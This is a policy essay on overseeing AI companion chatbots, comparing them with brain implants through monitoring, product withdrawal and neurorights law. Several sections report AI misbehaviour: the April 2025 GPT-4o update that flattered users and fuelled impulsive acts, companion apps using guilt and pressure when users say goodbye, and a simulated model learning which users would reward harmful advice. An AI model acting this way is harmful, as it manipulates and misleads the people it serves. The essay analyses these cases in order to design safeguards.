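AI companies have many users to monitor. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025). On 27 October, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI published estimates of how many people show signs of serious distress when they talk to ChatGPT.

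| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The last column assumes that the shares have stayed the same as ChatGPT has grown, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. One person can appear in more than one row, so adding the rows together could count some people more than once.

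These are counts of what software flagged, and OpenAI warns that they may change materially as its methods improve. Rare conditions are especially hard to count. If 100 of a million users are psychotic, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one healthy person in a thousand will flag 90 people who are ill and about 1,000 who are not. The company would then report a rate of 0.11% when the true rate was 0.01%. A detector can also flag too little. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that the company's safeguards sometimes failed to block content because the software underestimated how serious it was.

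Even if the figures are exactly right, they don't show whether ChatGPT harms people, because they count all suicidal users together. Some users may become suicidal because of the chatbot. Others were already suicidal and told it because it was available at three in the morning, and some of them may be alive because they did.

There is no good background rate to compare with OpenAI's 0.15%, which is a weekly figure based on what people type to ChatGPT. In surveys, somewhat more than 1% of American adults say they made a suicide plan, but those surveys cover the past year and rely on what people tell an interviewer. ChatGPT's users also differ from the general population in age and country. A fair comparison needs similar people, measured in the same way, who used a different version of ChatGPT or did not use it at all.

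Counts of flagged conversations can be misleading when used to compare versions of a chatbot. People may disclose suicidal thoughts more often to a warmer version, even if it doesn't make those thoughts more common. A colder version would then look safer because its users had stopped confiding in it. Finding out how users are doing requires asking them outside the chat.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

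On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it rewrote the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

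OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Engineers had combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked like an improvement by itself. One change added a reward for thumbs-up ratings. The company thinks that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

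The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with everyone else's. Those users liked it, and the company released it. Measures like these show how much people enjoy a product, but they don't show how it affects them.

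OpenAI didn't announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It later concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". Regulators couldn't handle the paperwork if they reviewed every edit, so they need a way to tell which updates count as design changes.

As this case shows, the amount of engineering in an update is a poor guide to whether it needs review, and so is a list of the components changed. If only a new model required review, a company could rewrite the persona's instructions without one, and OpenAI's Sunday-night repair shows how much those instructions can affect a chatbot's behavior. It would be better to run a fixed set of tests on the complete product before each update and require a review when the results move by more than a set amount. The results should be compared with those of the last version that passed a full review, not the previous version.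 Otherwise, a company with a two-point limit could make its chatbot 1.5 points more sycophantic ten times in a row without triggering a review of the 15-point change. The 835 approved changes to six spinal stimulators illustrate the risk of judging each change by itself.

Emergency repairs need an exception. Device makers can already make some safety improvements before the FDA approves them, provided they tell the agency. An AI company should similarly be able to undo a bad update immediately and explain why soon afterward.

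### What the FDA suggested in August 2026

The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices takes a similar approach. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the tests a device passed before sale would become a baseline, and the maker would repeat them after a change to the model, its instructions or its safeguards. The maker might also repeat them at regular intervals, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift (a gradual decline in performance). The FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of this supervising, and notes that these would need testing too.

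Regular testing matters because a chatbot can change even when its maker does nothing. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that current quality rules require a new check when the maker changes the design, but generative AI may drift without a design change. The company that supplies the underlying model may also update it. The FDA asks how device makers would learn of such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers. Innolitics has suggested repeating the tests every night, which would detect unannounced changes to the supplier's model.

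The FDA has not decided which changes would need its permission. According to Arnold & Porter, the options range from a note in the maker's own files to authorisation in advance. A middle option is the predetermined change control plan, in which a maker describes future changes and how it will test them, and the FDA approves the plan once. This works for changes the maker can foresee. It is less clear how anyone could have written a plan for the April update, since OpenAI did not expect the combination to behave as it did.

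Closer monitoring would let the FDA accept more uncertainty about a device before it is sold. Lenz is doubtful because the agency has offered this exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice, and because some of the monitoring may require new legal powers. The spinal stimulators are another reason for doubt, since a promise of close monitoring is of little use if reports are patchy and regulators take years to act on them.

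These ideas apply only to medical devices, so they leave out nearly every companion chatbot. Repeating the tests would also show only whether a chatbot's replies had got worse, not whether its users had become more dependent on it.

Most of what OpenAI publishes has the same limitation, because it measures the chatbot's replies and doesn't follow users over time. In October 2025 the company reported that an update had cut undesirable replies by 65 to 80% in real use, and that the new model met its standards in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built these tests from cases its models were handling badly, so the scores don't represent ordinary conversations. OpenAI has also made emotional reliance part of its standard testing for new models, which is an improvement. Sharma and colleagues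 didn't follow users over time either in their study of Claude conversations. California will require companion operators to report every year on matters such as referrals to crisis services, but those reports will also provide little information about how users fare.

### A monitoring system for companions

A workable system would start by defining what to report. Serious events might include a suicide attempt, a stay in a psychiatric hospital, or a user acting dangerously on a false belief that the companion had endorsed. As with implants, an event should be reported if the companion may have contributed to it, so that the company can't dismiss it by pointing to the user's history. The definitions need testing before use. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge replies to distressed users, the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

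Users, relatives and doctors should be able to report harm directly to a public body. McJunkin's case shows why the company shouldn't be the only one taking complaints. The company should also publish each year how many people used each version and for how long, figures that European implant makers must give their regulators. The spinal stimulator figures were so hard to interpret because they listed injuries without the number of users.

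Gradual changes, such as drifting away from a sister, need a different method because people don't report them. A company could invite a random sample of new users to join a paid panel before their first conversation. An outside research group would ask them about their friendships, their mood and the things they care about, then ask again after one, six and twelve months, using measures of personal change like those developed for implant patients. The group would have to keep contacting people who stopped using the app, because they may be the ones the app harmed. If a quarter of a panel of about 4,500 dropped out, around 3,400 people would remain, which is enough to compare two versions of the app and detect a rise in dependence from 21% to 25%.

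New versions would reach the public in stages. The company would give the update to a random 1% of users and keep another random 1% on the old version for at least four weeks. OpenAI's problem became obvious in two days, but attachment can take weeks to develop. At ChatGPT's size, each group would contain 12 million people, easily enough to detect whether a very rare harm had doubled. A companion app with 50,000 users could not detect that by itself, but it could still run the panel, and a regulator could combine its serious reports with those from similar apps.

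Outside researchers should be able to check the results. They could do this without taking the data away, by sending their calculations to the company's computers and receiving only totals, supervised by an auditor the company doesn't choose. Without some such access, the public has to trust a company's account of its own product, and AI companies have as much reason as Abbott or Medtronic to see problems as somebody else's fault.

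The company should also decide in advance what results would make it stop. For example, if dependence were four percentage points higher in the new group, it would hold the update at 1% and repeat the comparison with new users. If the difference appeared again, it would withdraw the update. If serious events doubled, it would restore the old version at once and investigate afterwards. Clinical trials often give such decisions to an independent committee, and an AI company could do the same. In April 2025, good ratings outweighed the concerns of people who thought the model felt off. A limit set beforehand would have been harder to argue with, but only if somebody had measured sycophancy.

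### Privacy, false alarms and doubtful causes

Software has to read conversations to look for psychosis in them, and people tell AI companions things they would tell nobody else. Companies already do this, as OpenAI's estimates show, but a legal duty would entrench the practice. The design above requires less of it than one might expect, because the panel relies on questionnaires from people who have agreed to take part, and the staged comparison needs only totals for each group. Human reviewers would read conversations only with the user's permission. This monitoring would miss some people, since somebody who believes he is under surveillance is unlikely to volunteer for a study. Lawmakers should also forbid companies from using monitoring data for advertising or to make the product more engaging. Even then, some users would confide less, which is a real drawback.

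False alarms are almost certain if a company measures enough things. With 20 independent measures, each with a 5% chance of looking worse by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Requiring the same measure to look worse again in a second group reduces this to about 5%. Pausing an update by mistake does little harm, because users who haven't received it keep the version they already have. Withdrawing an implant by mistake is much worse, since patients may need it and removing it takes surgery.

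Publicity can distort voluntary reports as well. After a newspaper story about a chatbot and a suicide, more families will wonder whether the chatbot played a role in their own case and file a report, even if the chatbot hasn't changed. Voluntary reports are useful for deciding what to investigate, but measuring how often harm occurs requires the panel and the comparison groups.

Often nobody can prove that an AI companion caused a particular breakdown, and a company may also object to reporting on those grounds. But American regulations state explicitly that a device report isn't an admission of fault. Regulators also don't need to settle each case. If users randomly assigned to a new version have breakdowns at twice the rate of users who kept the old one, and the groups are large enough to rule out luck, then the new version is causing breakdowns, even if nobody can say which of them would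 have happened anyway.

It is hard to stop a company from improving its figures without helping users. If regulators count conversations about suicide, the easiest way to lower the count is to train the AI companion to change the subject when a user mentions it. Questionnaires given outside the app would catch some of this, because those users would still be as unhappy as before and could report it there.

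## Withdrawal, removal and loss of support

When monitoring shows that a product is harming people, withdrawing it may not undo the harm. Doctors often describe deep brain stimulation as reversible, and an AI company could say the same of a chatbot that anyone can delete. "Reversible" can mean that someone can switch the device off, that its effects then fade, or that the person can return to their earlier life. The effects may continue after the device is off, and even if they fade, the person's marriage may already have ended.

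### Switching off, fading and going back

DBS patients can turn off their own stimulators, but the implants are hard to remove and stopping suddenly isn't always safe. A few people with Parkinson's disease whose batteries ran out after years of stimulation became dangerously stiff and feverish, and some died. Chatbot users can delete an app without that physical risk, but they can't keep a companion chatbot running once the company turns off its servers. A stimulator keeps working for a while after its maker closes.

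Many effects of stimulation fade once it stops. When clinicians turn off stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, tremor usually returns within minutes, stiffness and slowness within about an hour, and problems with walking over several hours. In dystonia, after years of treatment, relief sometimes lasts for weeks without stimulation. In a depression trial published in 2012, Holtzheimer, Mayberg and colleagues planned to turn off patients' stimulation after six months, but dropped this phase when the first three became seriously depressed again. Researchers have hardly any comparable evidence on whether changes in personality or values fade, or whether attachment to AI companions does. The shifts in political opinion that chatbots caused, however, mostly faded within months.

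Even if the effects of an implant or AI fade completely, that doesn't return users to their earlier lives. The Dutch patient whose mania ended when doctors adjusted his stimulator still had his debts. A user who neglected her friends for two years can delete her AI companion, but she may not regain those friendships. Some people also have good reason not to want their earlier lives back.

### A warning light

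Rita Leggett, an Australian, had suffered violent seizures since early childhood. According to Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman's brain changed her life*, she couldn't go to the supermarket alone. In 2010 she joined a trial of an implant made by NeuroVista, which recorded her brain activity and warned her when a seizure was likely. downes.ca's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes the first alert, at the hairdresser's. Her external unit showed a white light, then a red one, and she had time to get home and into bed.

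The ethicist Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed trial participants for *Embodiment and Estrangement*. Leggett, who appears there as Patient 6, said the device had seemed like an alien at first and later like a teddy bear. It made her more confident and better at making decisions, and she said, "With this device I found myself."

NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013. Nobody would be there to replace a flat battery or deal with a broken lead, so the implant had to come out. Leggett and her husband had hoped to buy it. She was grateful to the staff, who let her keep it as long as they could, but felt that she had left part of herself behind.

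Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook later argued that the company had created a new person and that removing the device ended that person's existence. On Pugh's account of identity this is an exaggeration, since Leggett kept her memories and knew what she had lost. Still, what she lost mattered more to her than a piece of equipment. Her experience was not typical. *Narrative Devices* notes that only two of the six participants interviewed described a changed sense of self, and the other participant's experience was at the opposite extreme.

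NeuroVista's implant changed her life by giving her information, which she read from a light and acted on. It never stimulated her brain. Her case is therefore closer to that of an AI companion than most implant cases are, because it shows that someone can come to depend deeply on a device that only provides information.

### Implants that outlasted their makers

Second Sight's Argus II gave blind people a crude form of vision through electrodes on the retina. The company began phasing it out in 2019 and nearly collapsed the next year, leaving more than 350 users without repairs or upgrades, according to Fierce Biotech. One user, Ross Doerr, said the company had not contacted any of its patients, according to reporting quoted in pslhub's *Bionic eyes*. He found out when he called his rehabilitation therapist, who had just lost her job. Another user's implant beeped a few times and failed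 while she was changing trains in New York, and she lost the patches of light she relied on, according to Science Friday. Once repairs stopped, anyone with a working device could lose this vision if a part broke. A dead implant can also complicate an MRI scan.

Markus Möllmann-Bohle had suffered from cluster headaches since 1987, and from 2006 he had as many as eight hour-long attacks a day (Drew, 2022, *Abandoned*). A stimulator from the start-up Autonomic Technologies brought him relief. The implant sits under the cheekbone and has no power source of its own, so he had to hold a transmitter against his face to make it work (Hackaday, *Hacking Headaches*). The company closed in 2019, leaving more than 700 people with the implant. Their doctors lost access to the software that adjusted it, and the transmitters' batteries were wearing out. Möllmann-Bohle, an electrical engineer, opened his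 transmitter and replaced the battery himself.

Premarket approval and harm reporting are meant to deal with products that don't work or that hurt people. These products worked for many of their users, but the companies that made them failed. According to Neurotech Reports, mostly investors and entrepreneurs suffer when a treatment fails, but when a company with a working treatment fails, its patients suffer too. Implant Register's *The human cost of neurotechnology failure* (2022) reports that surgeons usually leave such implants in place because removal is too expensive or risky, or seems unnecessary.

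### What implant makers owe their patients

The main international standard for medical research is the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki. Since its revision in October 2024, it has required sponsors and researchers to arrange, before a trial starts, for participants to keep receiving an intervention afterwards if they still need it and it proved beneficial and reasonably safe. An ethics committee must approve any exception, and participants must learn of the arrangements before they consent. The declaration isn't a law, and it doesn't guarantee funding for continued treatment if the sponsor goes bankrupt.

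American regulations require less. Researchers must tell participants whether any treatment or compensation is available for injuries, but they don't have to offer any, and no general rule requires a sponsor to maintain an implant after a trial or pay for its removal. For some brain-implant grants, the National Institutes of Health, a major public funder, asks applicants to plan for participants' care after the study. But the grant ends with the study, and participants may keep their implants for decades.

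Most of these rules don't cover people who receive an approved device, because they aren't research participants. Since 10 January 2025, EU law has required a maker that expects to stop supplying a device to warn authorities, hospitals and doctors, normally six months ahead, if the interruption could seriously harm patients. The maker doesn't have to tell patients directly or keep producing spare parts. EU countries must also ensure that an implant's technical documents are kept if its maker goes bankrupt, but the documents are kept for the authorities, so an engineer like Möllmann-Bohle couldn't simply ask for the circuit diagram. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a review of research on removing implants, reports growing recognition that existing laws may be inadequate.

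The gap is mostly financial. A company's promise to provide support is worth little if it depends on the company surviving. The company could pay into a protected fund each time a surgeon fitted one of its devices, and the fund could cover parts or removal if the company closed.

### Replika's update of February 2023

Replika is a companion app, and roughly half its users had a romantic relationship with their companion. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company behind the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic role-play worldwide, without warning users. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied, "let's change the subject". Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, the company let users who had joined before February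 go back to the earlier version.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Posts containing terms related to mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Negativity did not rise similarly in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so the change itself was very probably the cause. The mental health figures are less certain. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression, only 34 explicitly mentioned the writer's own struggle, though 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika.

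The researchers then asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. They told about half, chosen at random, that it had made their companion cold, and told the rest that their companion hadn't changed. On a 100-point scale, people with a cold companion rated their mourning at 51 on average, but at 39 if the company also let them return to the old version. Offering the old version to people whose companion hadn't changed raised mourning from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden change. In a separate experiment, mourning averaged 40 among people who imagined an improvement that let their companion love hundreds of users at once. People may react differently to a real loss.

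### GPT-4o's two departures

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that users could now adjust the warmth of newer models and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If the total was about 800 million, that would be 800,000 people, and the percentage was low partly because most users didn't pay and so couldn't choose the model. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI retired GPT-4o partly because it had difficulty reducing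 the model's potential harms. Software developers kept access, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that their access will end in January 2027.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Users who complained of losing their choice were more likely to talk about rights. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that made a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called for access to GPT-4o. About 12% called for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or a better replacement, and only 1% for compensation or similar redress.

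The protesters were a vocal minority. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and neither study measured effects on users' health. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes later research by De Freitas that compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each company's change. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The reaction may have been milder for ChatGPT because OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, or because most people use ChatGPT for things other than companionship.

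### A companion company goes bankrupt

AI companies can fail, just as implant makers do. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It still had about 12 million monthly users but was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to 爱范儿's *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026). In early December the company chose a buyer that plans to keep the app running (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

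Character.ai's sale covers 21 million user accounts and still needs a court hearing, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Attorneys general from 39 states and Washington, DC, had asked for nine conditions to protect users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the standard contract for bidders, though the court could still add them. When a companion company fails, its users' most private conversations may go to a new owner they didn't choose, which is a different problem from the unsupported hardware that patients are left with when an implant company fails.

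### What happens when a user says goodbye

Some companions also make it hard for users to leave. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues had a language model play the user in short chats with six companion apps. After four exchanges, the model said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to this goodbye from each app and found emotional manipulation in roughly four in ten. Some replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion or pressed the user with questions. Others ignored the goodbye or hinted at something the user would miss.

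The researchers then tested such replies on about 3,300 American adults. People sent up to 14 times as many messages after a manipulative reply as after a neutral one. They stayed mainly because they were curious or annoyed, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. A company that judged its app by time spent would count this as an improvement, although many of the extra messages came from people arguing with the chatbot about its attempts to keep them there.

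### Duties that could carry over

The easiest duty to apply would be a design rule that an AI companion must end the conversation when the user says goodbye, just as a patient can have her brain stimulator turned off without having to argue with it. The same rule should cover cancelling a subscription and deleting an account.

A notice requirement would also work well for AI. OpenAI gave users about two weeks' notice in 2026, and Replika gave its users none. Six months, the period in Europe's device rule, seems reasonable for a planned retirement, with an exception when a model is dangerous. Companies should notify users directly, because users have no doctor to pass the message on.

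It is less clear whether gradual withdrawal would help. Doctors taper some drugs because the body needs time to adjust, but nobody has tested whether this works for AI companions. A forum summary of an MIT Media Lab paper, *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, reports that users who think a loss is reversible may get stuck trying to restore the old personality. Gradual withdrawal could therefore prolong the distress, and GPT-4o's return in August 2025 may have led users to expect another return. A fixed final date would at least avoid false hope. Companies could randomly assign users to a sudden or a gradual ending, with the same notice for both, and ask how they were three months later.

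Data export is useful but can't preserve an AI companion. A transcript records what the character said, but 爱范儿 points out that it can't show how the character would reply next. The reply depends on the model, stored memories, persona and safety rules. Users should still get their conversations, memories and persona instructions in a form that another app can read, though some won't want them. In 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026), a restaurant owner who lost her AI lover chose not to move him to another service, while others tried to rebuild theirs from hundreds of thousands of words of chat.

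A duty of continued access is the hardest to justify. The Declaration of Helsinki limits it to people who still need something that a trial found beneficial and reasonably safe. Leggett had a good claim under that standard, and someone whose depression was relieved by a chatbot in a trial might have one too. Most AI companions have no such evidence, and keeping every old model running would be expensive. A company could keep the old version available during the notice period without promising to run it forever. If the Replika experiment is a guide, this should reduce distress.

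### When the user is dependent

Any of these duties might keep people attached to something that is bad for them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions could lead its users to oppose its retirement. If protests could force a company to keep such a model, the most manipulative models would be the hardest to withdraw. Similarly, the woman who neglected her family to stimulate her own thalamus would presumably have objected to losing the button that let her do it.

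China has acted on this worry. New rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 banned services that induce emotional dependence. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that two large platforms, Doubao and Qwen, removed their custom characters that day. Qwen shut them down immediately, while Doubao gave users three months to transfer theirs to a sister app. One woman had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a character based on her former boyfriend. She had become addicted, and it had made her cling to the past, but when she lost it she was overcome with grief and paid for a replacement on another platform. A 24-year-old student, who had talked to her character for more than five hours a day, said the character had pulled her out of a spiral of self-doubt.

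Neither woman's account shows what would have been best for her in the long run. People in the deactivation experiment became slightly less lonely without AI, but unlike someone who loses a companion she depends on, they had volunteered to stop and knew they could return after two weeks.

The objection is a good reason not to require companies to keep companions running indefinitely, but it doesn't justify letting them shut companions down without warning, since dependent users are the ones a sudden ending is most likely to hurt. A doctor who takes a patient off a sedative still has to manage the withdrawal. A company that has encouraged dependence should likewise have to pay for an orderly ending, including a way for distressed users to reach a person. If the model is dangerous, for instance because it confirms delusions, the company should switch it off at once and offer that help afterwards.

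## Neurorights laws and what they protect

Since 2017, some ethicists and neuroscientists have argued that people should have legal rights over their own brains and minds, whatever product is involved. These rights, which supporters call neurorights, are separate from makers' duties to test, monitor or wind down their products. Chile has amended its constitution in response, and several American states have passed laws on neural data, which is information produced by measuring activity in the nervous system.

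The wording of such laws determines whether they would protect the user of an AI companion. Suppose Martin, a widower, talks to a companion every evening for six months. He never writes that he is lonely, but the system infers it from what he says and how late he stays online. It starts suggesting paid extras on his worst evenings. Before a vote on a local tax, it keeps bringing up arguments for one side. Martin ends up spending more and changing his mind about the tax, although no device has ever measured his brain.

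### Two lists of rights

Cognitive liberty is the oldest of the proposed rights. *On Neurorights* traces it to the early 2000s, and Bublitz later defined it as the right both to use neurotechnology to change one's own mental states and to refuse to do so. In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno (2017) adopted only the right to refuse coercive uses of neurotechnology, and added three more rights.

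A right to mental privacy would protect information that a device records from the brain. People can't choose which brainwaves a headset picks up, as they usually can with what they post online. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste warn in *Mental privacy* that consumer devices worn on the scalp can already infer attention, emotion and arousal. Ienca and Andorno want to protect such information before the person has put it into speech or writing. Martin's messages are already in writing, so this right would not protect them.

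A right to mental integrity would protect people against harmful changes to their minds. Ienca and Andorno count something as a violation only if someone gains direct access to a person's neural signalling and manipulates it, the person has not given informed consent, and physical or psychological harm follows. The requirement of direct access excludes every chatbot. The consent requirement is a problem even for implants, because Ienca and Andorno also want the right to protect deep brain stimulation patients from harm out of proportion to the benefit, and those patients have consented.

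The right to psychological continuity comes closest to covering Martin's case. It would protect a person's habitual thoughts, preferences and choices from changes that others make without consent, even if those changes cause no harm. Ienca and Andorno apply it to subliminal advertising, which reaches people through their eyes and ears. But viewers can't consciously perceive a subliminal image, whereas Martin reads every word the companion writes. The right also protects preferences by protecting the "underlying neural functioning", so a court would have to interpret it broadly to cover a conversation.

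Ienca and Andorno accept that interrogators invaded mental privacy long before brain scanners existed, and that hypnotists and drugs threatened mental integrity. They concentrate on neurotechnology because they consider the older methods much less accurate and effective. That factual judgment, made in 2017, looks weaker now. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a small language model learned from hints in conversation which users would reward harmful advice. The persuasion experiments support the judgment better, since personal details barely made the models more persuasive.

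The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues drew up a rival list, which the Neurorights Foundation promotes. *Neurorights vs. neuroprediction and lie detection* lists its five rights: mental privacy, free will, personal identity, fair access to technology that augments the mind, and protection from biased algorithms. Mental privacy is on both lists, and personal identity roughly matches psychological continuity. Ienca and Andorno's proposal has no equivalent of fair access or protection from bias, and Yuste's list has no separate right to mental integrity.

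A right to free will doesn't mention neural signals, so it might seem to help Martin, but a judge would need a test for when someone's will is free, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. The foundation has also become more cautious. According to *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, it has removed its statement calling for new human rights from its website.

### Chile's amendment

Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026), a critical history of the reform, reports that Senator Guido Girardi began working on the reform with Yuste in 2019. The original proposal contained five new rights modelled on Yuste's. Legislators struggled to define terms such as "mind" and "thought" and settled for a more general text.

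Chile's constitutional amendment, published in October 2021, requires scientific and technological development to serve people and to respect life and physical and psychological integrity. It also instructs legislators to regulate the use of technology on people, with special protection for brain activity and the information drawn from it. The lower house approved the reform by 143 votes to none, with one abstention. Belisario and colleagues take the near-unanimous vote as a sign that nobody had debated the reform properly.

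A separate bill was meant to supply the details, but it has been pending since 2020 and seems unlikely to advance. Critics cited by Belisario and colleagues say it defined neurotechnology so broadly that it endangered established treatments, including deep brain stimulation. It would also have barred brain-computer interfaces for patients who can't consent, including some who can't speak or move and might have no other way to communicate.

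### Girardi against Emotiv

Girardi himself brought the first test of the amendment. In March 2022 he received an Insight, a headset from the American company Emotiv that records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. He accepted the company's terms and chose the free licence, then found that Emotiv had stored his recordings in its cloud and that he couldn't export them without paying. The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) adds that the privacy policy let the company share the data with third parties for purposes he hadn't specifically approved.

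Girardi asked the courts to make Emotiv delete his data, change its privacy policy for Chilean users and stop selling the Insight in Chile until it had done so. Emotiv replied that he had given express consent, that he could have asked for deletion at any time, and that it used only anonymised data for research. An appeals court in Santiago rejected his claim in May 2023 because the dangers he described were hypothetical. The court still told Emotiv to delete his data within 15 days, because the company was willing to do so.

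The Supreme Court of Chile (2023) overturned that decision on 9 August. The judges cited the amendment, but based their most specific argument on an older law about research on human beings. Under that law, a scientist needs express consent from a person who knows the purpose of the research. The judges held that buying a headset and accepting its terms doesn't amount to such consent, even if the company anonymises the data afterwards. They also held that the authorities should examine a new technology of this kind before anyone sells it. They found violations of Girardi's rights to psychological integrity and privacy.

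The court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data at once and the health and customs authorities to assess the device. It didn't ban sales or rewrite the privacy policy.

*El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre “neuroderechos”* (Pino Pino, 2025) argues that the Girardi case was an ordinary data protection case. The judges mentioned the new constitutional text without interpreting it, and Girardi had not shown any concrete harm. The health authority had already told the lower court that Emotiv's Insight headset needed no authorisation. *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* (Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino) supports neurorights and argues that data protection law is inadequate for brain data, but even it says the court could have used the existing law by classifying brain data as sensitive.

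Pino Pino has the better reading of the case. Girardi would have got his data deleted under either decision, so the amendment made little practical difference to him. The ruling's most useful idea is that a company that collects people's information for one purpose can't use it for another without their knowledge and approval. Martin could make the same argument about the companion. He told it about his evenings for company, and it used what he said to sell him things. However, the judges took that idea from the law on scientific research, and selling extras isn't research.

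Martin's lawyer could make two arguments from the text of Chile's constitution. The stronger one relies on the general requirement that technology respect psychological integrity, which doesn't depend on a sensor. The other is that everything Martin types comes from his brain activity, but that reading would also give special protection to every email in Chile.

### Four American definitions

American legislators have mostly added neural data to existing privacy laws. *On the Same Wavelength* (Browning, 2025) describes how Colorado was the first state to include neural data in the sensitive data that companies must safeguard, and how California followed. Montana and Connecticut came later. The states define neural data differently, and these definitions determine which devices each law covers.

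| State | In force since | Activity that counts | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | August 2024 | Central or peripheral nervous system | Covers data used, or intended to be used, for identification |
| California | January 2025 | Central or peripheral nervous system | Excludes data inferred from non-neural information |
| Montana | October 2025 | Central or peripheral nervous system | Excludes physical effects such as pupil dilation, movement and breathing rate |
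| Connecticut | July 2026 | Central nervous system only | Leaves out nerves beyond the brain and spinal cord |

Connecticut's definition of neural data covers only the central nervous system, which is the brain and spinal cord. California's also covers the peripheral nerves, which connect the central nervous system to the rest of the body. A wristband that reads nerve signals on their way to the hand could therefore produce neural data in California but not in Connecticut.

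Colorado's law has a stranger limit: it covers brain data only if the data is used, or intended to be used, to identify someone. Brain signals can identify people. Ienca and Andorno describe an experiment in which a computer recognised 45 volunteers with 94% accuracy from their brains' responses to acronyms such as FBI and DVD. But a company that used a headset only to estimate its customers' moods could argue that its data fell outside the definition because it wasn't trying to identify anyone.

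None of the four laws protects Martin, because nobody measured his nervous system. His typing is a physical movement, which Montana's law explicitly excludes, and California's excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information".

California's exclusion has a sensible purpose. Peripheral nerves take part in every movement, so without some limit, a company that counted a user's steps might be handling neural data. But if a company concluded from a headset's brain measurements that Martin was lonely, it would probably have to treat that conclusion as sensitive, while the neural data rules don't apply when an AI companion infers the same thing from his messages. This is odd, because six months of confidences may well reveal more about him than a cheap headset could.

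Other parts of the same privacy laws help Martin somewhat. California's definition of personal information includes inferences a company draws to build a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes or psychological trends. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can ask to see such inferences even when the company generated them itself. If the company had recorded that Martin was lonely, he could therefore find out.

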